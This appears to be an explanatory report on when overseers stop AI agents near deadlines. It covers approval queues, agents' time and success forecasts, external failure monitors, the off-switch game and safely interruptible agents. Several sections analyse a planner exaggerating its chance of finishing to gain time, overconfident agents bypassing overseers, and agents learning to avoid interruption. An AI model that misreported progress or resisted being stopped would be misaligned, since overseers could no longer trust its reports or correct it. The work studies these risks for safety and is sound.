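Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, in data from late 2025 and early 2026, that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic interprets both increases as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

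These percentages count prompts, sessions and turns respectively, so an operator cannot combine them into a single rate of human control. They also do not show whether people interrupted at the right time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and probably few users faced a hard deadline. However, in 17 percent of the interruptions that Anthropic's model classified, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so some users were already applying their own stopping rule.

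### When many agents need an answer at once

Suppose each database planner already has a sound repair that needs only an engineer's approval, and the engineer takes 3 minutes on average to handle a request. The overseer then needs the engineer's answer instead of the planner's result, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of an answer in the next minute is above the 5 percent threshold calculated earlier.

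That chance depends on the queue. If requests arrive at random, handling times vary widely, and the engineer answers requests in order, a standard result in queueing theory gives it as

1 − e^(−(1 − ρ)/s),

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the time that the engineer is busy.

| Engineer busy | Average time to an answer | Chance of an answer in the next minute | Chance of an answer within 8 minutes |
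|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 3 minutes | 28% | 93% |
| 50% | 6 minutes | 15% | 74% |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 6% | 41% |
| 90% | 30 minutes | 3% | 23% |

Once the engineer is busy more than about 85 percent of the time, the overseer should impose the fallback at once, even though the repair is sound and the last safe moment to switch is still eight minutes away. Response times from quiet days would mislead the overseer because, as with a server, delays grow slowly at first and then very quickly as the workload rises.

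The latest safe time to switch stays at minute 8 as long as the fallback starts automatically. If the engineer has to start it, and the average wait is 15 minutes, it may already be too late to switch safely when the alarm sounds.

When a shared cause such as a power cut produces a burst of alarms instead of a steady flow, the overseer can plan around the queue directly. Suppose five databases raise the alarm together and each approval takes 3 minutes. The engineer can approve two repairs, at minutes 3 and 6, which are worth 91 and 82. A third approval would come at minute 9, after the last safe moment to switch to read-only mode, so any delay would crash that database. If the other three databases wait until minute 8 to switch, they are worth 16 each and the total is 221. If they switch immediately, they are worth 40 each and the total is 293. The databases that the engineer cannot reach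 should therefore switch earlier, and the engineer should use the two approvals where a repair would improve most on the fallback.

Fallbacks may also have to start earlier because they share limited capacity. If the storage system can switch only two databases at a time, ten databases need five rounds of 2 minutes each. The last round must begin by minute 8, so the first must begin at minute 0. An overseer that calculated the latest safe switch for each database separately would start all ten at minute 8 and lose most of them. Waymo's cars had a similar problem, since a street has room for a few stopped cars but not for hundreds.

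*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person in advance. Above that limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing the agents is a poor choice when the deadline is external, and pausing an agent is safe only if its task can wait or has a fallback. The framework also suggests letting an automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, which would shorten the review queue before an emergency begins.

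Requests with a common cause may also share an answer. If one network fault is filling fifty disks with the same error log and the overseer groups the requests, the engineer can give one approval to move the log on all of them. A mistake in that answer would affect all fifty databases, so it may deserve more than three minutes of the engineer's time.

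## Whether the overseer can rely on the planner's account of its progress

An overseer could ask the planner how long it needs and how likely it is to succeed, but there are three reasons to be careful with the answer. The planner may honestly misjudge itself. The records the overseer uses to interpret the answer may come from a different model or kind of task. And a planner that gains from continuing may tailor its answer to how the overseer will use it, which would break the last premise of the argument for stopping.

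### How long the planner expects to take

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks, from science questions to large software projects. Each agent predicted how long it would need for a task, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
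| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times | 3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |

Sol's error was mostly a consistent overestimate, so an overseer could improve Sol's forecasts by dividing them by three. This would not work for Fable, whose forecasts were only slightly too long on average but typically missed by a factor of 2.6 in either direction.

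A planner that overestimates how long it needs can lead the overseer to force the fallback too soon. If the database planner needs 4 minutes but forecasts 12, the overseer will impose read-only mode at once, which is worth 40, and miss a repair worth 88.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found larger errors in older models on 68 shorter tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was six times too long. In each of 11 pairs of tasks, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two pairs. It seems to have judged time by how hard each task looked.

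Agents can report elapsed time more accurately, but mainly because they can look it up. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long a finished run had taken, its answer was typically off by 7 percent. After they removed timestamps and other clues from the record, it was off by a factor of 5.4, mostly because of short questions. An overseer can measure elapsed time with its own clock, so it doesn't need the agent's report.

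### How likely the planner thinks it is to succeed

Agents tend to be far too confident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model that wrote the solution, then reviewed each one and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate |
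|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

When Gemini estimated that it was almost certain to succeed, its solutions worked only about 20 percent of the time. A database repair with a 20 percent chance of success would have an expected value of −140, but an overseer that relied on Gemini's estimate would calculate a value of nearly 100.

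Other studies found the same bias in predictions models made before starting work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success rate on 1,140 short coding tasks, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which used command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five leading agents predicted at each step how much more of their budget they would need. They were consistently too optimistic and kept using it on tasks they were unlikely to finish.

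An overseer will stop the planner too early if the planner overestimates how long it needs, and will wait too long or use a bad plan if the planner is too confident of success. Because these errors have opposite effects, discounting everything the planner reports would not correct both.

Doubts that arise during a run aren't much more useful. Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average fell from 58 to 37 to 17 percent. But it fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and by 38 in runs that failed, so an overseer that treated falling confidence as a warning would have stopped good runs at least as readily as bad ones. Gemini's estimates, however, became somewhat more informative as its runs progressed.

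Training can improve these reports. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its chance of eventual success with every action. If c is the stated chance and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main reward for honesty was

1 − (c − Y)².

When the true chance is p, this reward averages 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when the agent reports c = p.

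In a text-based simulation of household tasks, among the most confident tenth of the agent's early reports, 56 to 66 percent came from successful runs after training, compared with 49 percent before. Overall, about 20 percent of runs succeeded. But the agent had mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. When it attempted the same task several times, training did not measurably help it tell good attempts from bad ones. In a second simulation, training did help with this, but only in the first few steps. Such reports could help an overseer decide whether to start a planner, but they are less useful for deciding whether to give a particular search more time.

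### When records go out of date

A forecast based on past runs can be wrong even if the planner is honest. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through a commercial service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The model cannot directly detect which of these it is running on.

If only the speed has changed, the operator can stretch or compress the old performance profile. In the first database search described earlier, the completion rates in the first three minutes were 20, 12 and 7 percent, and the overseer should stop waiting after minute 3. At half the speed, the rates in the first five minutes would be about 11, 11, 6, 6 and 4 percent, if the chance of finishing is spread evenly within each original minute. With the threshold still at 5 percent, the overseer should wait through minute 4.

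A new model or a new kind of emergency can also change the shape of the profile, in which case the operator must collect new outcome data. Stated probabilities are commonly recalibrated by fitting a smooth curve that maps them to observed success rates. By one measure, this worked very well for GPT-5.2-Codex, whose average gap between stated and observed rates fell from 42 percentage points to 1.

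But that kind of recalibration keeps the plans in the same order of confidence. If a planner's confident and doubtful plans succeed equally often, the best correction is to assign the same probability to all of them. For GPT-5.2-Codex, that would be about 35 percent. This figure would be accurate on average, but a repair needs an 80 percent chance of working, so the overseer would always impose the fallback. An operator should therefore check whether the planner reports higher confidence in plans that succeed than in plans that fail before recalibrating its reports.

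Recalibration also requires about 250 outcomes if the operator wants to estimate a success rate near 80 percent to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence. The outcomes must come from the current model on the current mix of tasks. Before replacing a model, the operator could collect them by running the new model on saved copies of past emergencies.

### Early warnings from outside the planner

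A separate program can look for signs of failure in the record of a run without asking the planner. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, trained such a program using only the final outcomes of past runs. Detecting failure this way is difficult because most of a failed run looks normal. When three language models reviewed completed failures, they rated only 5 to 11 percent of the turns as highly relevant to the outcome. The first such turn came, on average, 59 to 84 percent of the way through the run.

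The monitor combines two estimates. The first comes from a small network that predicts failure from the whole record so far. It reacts early but is less accurate. The second is based on the few turns that matter. During training, a network gives each turn k a risk score s_k and a weight π_k, so that Σ π_k s_k predicts whether the run failed. The weights depend on the complete run, so another network learns to approximate them from the record up to that point. The monitor uses the ten largest contributions to the sum so far to adjust the first estimate.

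A policy then decides at each turn whether to raise an alert or wait. It maximises

α × accuracy − (1 − α) × delay,

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the operator can change without retraining. The table compares this monitor with the best of three large language models that estimated the chance of failure at every turn. The combined score rewards both accuracy and early alerts.

| Type of run | Best accuracy, new monitor | Best accuracy, language model | Combined score, new monitor | Combined score, language model |
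|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 87.4% | 87.2% | 0.734 | 0.710 |
| Booking appointments | 80.8% | 72.7% | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| Persuading people to donate | 77.5% | 71.6% | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| Agents using apps | 78.8% | 78.5% | 0.744 | 0.719 |
| Agents doing simulated household tasks | 94.3% | 96.6% | 0.896 | 0.846 |

The new monitor had the better combined score in every comparison, though its lead in accuracy was negligible for customer support and app use. The language models in the comparison are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The monitor was also faster, which matters when a deadline is close: it took at most about a tenth of a second per decision, while GPT-5.2 took 3 to 4 seconds.

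A version that relied only on evidence from individual turns was slow but reached 89.0 percent accuracy in customer support. With a simple alert threshold, the combined estimate reached only 81.3 percent, but its combined score was much better (0.698 versus 0.574) because its alerts came earlier.

The monitor's training treated a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad. For the database, a failed repair does four times as much harm as a needless fallback, so an overseer should act on a smaller chance of failure than this monitor would. The study did not measure whether acting on the alerts improved results, or how well the monitor works with agents it has not seen.

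#### How the cost of delay moves the stopping time

Baidya and colleagues also proved that, for an ideal policy, a higher cost of delay never leads to a later stop. Let U be the value of stopping now, λ the penalty for one more step, and C(λ) the expected value of what follows if monitoring continues. The ideal policy stops when

U ≥ C(λ) − λ.

Raising λ leaves U unchanged but lowers the right-hand side, because it increases the penalty for the next step and for every later step that C(λ) takes into account. So if the policy would stop under a low penalty, it would also stop under a higher one in the same situation. In the first database search, for example, the overseer waits three minutes if the penalty is 3 per minute and two minutes if it is 6.

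The proof assumes that the penalty does not affect how a run continues, so it does not cover a planner that works or reports differently under a stricter overseer. The theorem also does not guarantee anything about the trained policy, although in tests the policy's alerts generally came later when α put more weight on accuracy.

### A planner that gains from continuing

None of this evidence shows that agents distort their reports to get more time, but training could give them a reason to. If a planner is rewarded for completing a repair and gets nothing when the overseer stops it, another minute always raises its expected reward, however small the chance of success. If it is instead rewarded for the value of the final result, including results from the fallback, it gains from another minute only when the overseer would want to grant one.

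A planner rewarded for honest forecasts can still benefit from exaggerating its chance of finishing if the overseer uses those forecasts to decide whether it continues. Suppose the planner has a 3 percent chance of finishing in the next minute and the overseer requires at least 5 percent to let it continue. Under Hathidara's reward, reporting 5 percent instead of 3 lowers the expected score by (0.05 − 0.03)², or 0.0004. Even a small gain from continuing would outweigh that loss. This conflict did not arise in Hathidara's experiments because the reports did not determine whether a run continued.

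#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose an action and let the person decide. It aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the planner is 90 percent sure that it is good. Its options have these expected values:

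- Acting alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the overseer blocks the action if it is bad.
- Deferring to an overseer that errs 30 percent of the time is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 6.

So the planner would defer to the perfect overseer but not to the fallible one. In this example, it gains by deferring only if the overseer's error rate is below 10 percent, the planner's own chance of being wrong. A planner that was only 60 percent sure would expect 2 from acting alone and 3 from deferring to the same fallible overseer.

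Overconfidence can therefore make a planner bypass an overseer that knows better. If the planner believes it is right 90 percent of the time but is actually right 60 percent of the time, it will act alone and get 2 on average when it could have had 3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, they derived a more general result. If the machine's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

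Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the machine is uncertain and the person is discerning, and less attractive when the person often overrules the machine.

Designers cannot solve the problem just by making the machine very unsure of itself, because that would make it less useful. The loss of usefulness was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

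#### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a programming error in the machine's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey, so safety would depend on the part of the system that is hardest to get right. Carey prefers designs that depend on fewer things going right, such as one in which a small, verified module follows shutdown commands.

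Researchers disagree about whether a machine should ever overrule a person. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is "a feature" or "a bug" that a machine's deference depends on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But a planner that overrules only incompetent people must be able to recognise them, and an overconfident planner will too often judge people incompetent.

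Later work also shows how much the incentive depends on the setting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to leave its off-switch working. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a machine of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never asks for a needless shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed. Either could fail in an emergency, because an engineer may well stop the planner by mistake or know something it does not.

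The original game has a single decision, while an overseer may decide every minute. An agent has an incentive to defer to a stop only if the stop carries information about the action's value. If the person chose at random, the agent would have no such incentive. A planner might treat a fixed time limit as equally arbitrary unless it understands why the operators chose it.

#### Learning to ignore interruptions

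Another approach is to keep interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after enough learning, it acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as

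reward now + γ × value of the best next action,

where γ is a discount on future rewards. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the next action that the agent actually takes. If an interruption forces that action, Sarsa learns from it, while Q-learning still assumes the best one.

In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can earn 0.9 per step without interruption, or earn 1 per step and risk interruptions that reduce some rewards to zero. With a discount factor γ of one half, the safe option is worth 1.8 in total, and the other is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if they occur at least half the time. Sarsa learns to avoid the interruptions, but Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced.

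The proofs for both methods assume a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation again and again. Constant interruptions could prevent that, so the agent must sometimes ignore the button during learning, with a probability that shrinks over time. Under one permitted schedule, the button works 90 percent of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99 percent after 10,000. Few operators would accept such a button on a live system, but if the agent finishes learning before it goes live, they can interrupt it every time.

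Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly can also be safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes one family of these, policy-gradient methods, as not safely interruptible without changes. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language-model agents.

Deadlines raise a further difficulty because an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it might start a 12-minute data migration at minute 5. The overseer wants a planner that does not resist being stopped but prepares for it, for example by leaving the database in a safe state. Orseau and Armstrong recognised that interruptions announced in advance call for such preparation and might need a completely different solution.

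### What the overseer can measure for itself

Elapsed time is the easiest thing for an overseer to measure without relying on the planner's account. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, a program outside the agent's workspace kept the time, so the agent could read a clock but not change the recorded result. Such a timer is enough to enforce a deadline, but it does not show how the agent used the time. When the researchers asked Astra to work for a set period, it finished within 5 percent of that period in 63 percent of runs. Astra was still making progress near the end in only 11 of 49 such runs on practical tasks. It was re-checking earlier work in 24 and waiting after apparently finishing in the other 14. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that such waiting is not evidence of an attempt to evade monitoring.

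The overseer can learn a little more by counting steps. Hathidara found that, in recorded runs from two of three simulations, the number of steps and the length of the output predicted failure better than the trained agent's confidence did. Long runs were more likely to fail, but the step count doesn't help at the start of a run.

An overseer can also test the plan itself, for example by trying the repair on a copy of the database. Testing can reveal that a plan does not work even when the planner is confident in it, but it takes time, and the copy may lack the live system's traffic. Testing also cannot show how close an unfinished plan is to completion.

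If there is no suitable test, a second model can review the plan. Asking it to look for bugs works better than asking whether the plan is correct. In one case that Kaddour and colleagues describe, an ordinary reviewer gave a faulty fix an 85 percent chance of being right. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25 percent, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the missing data. Reviews that looked for bugs took almost twice as many steps. Agreement between models is weak evidence. Before any work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

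Past outcomes provide the completion rates that the stopping rule needs, but they alone can't be used to tell whether the planner has changed its behaviour in response to the rule. Operators can test for that by running the planner on copies of past emergencies, with the old or new rule chosen at random for each run. Suppose that under the old rule, the planner finished a repair within a minute of reporting it nearly ready 11 percent of the time. If the figure is 4 percent under the new rule, the report no longer justifies waiting. Detecting a drop of that size with 80 percent probability would take roughly 220 such reports under each rule.
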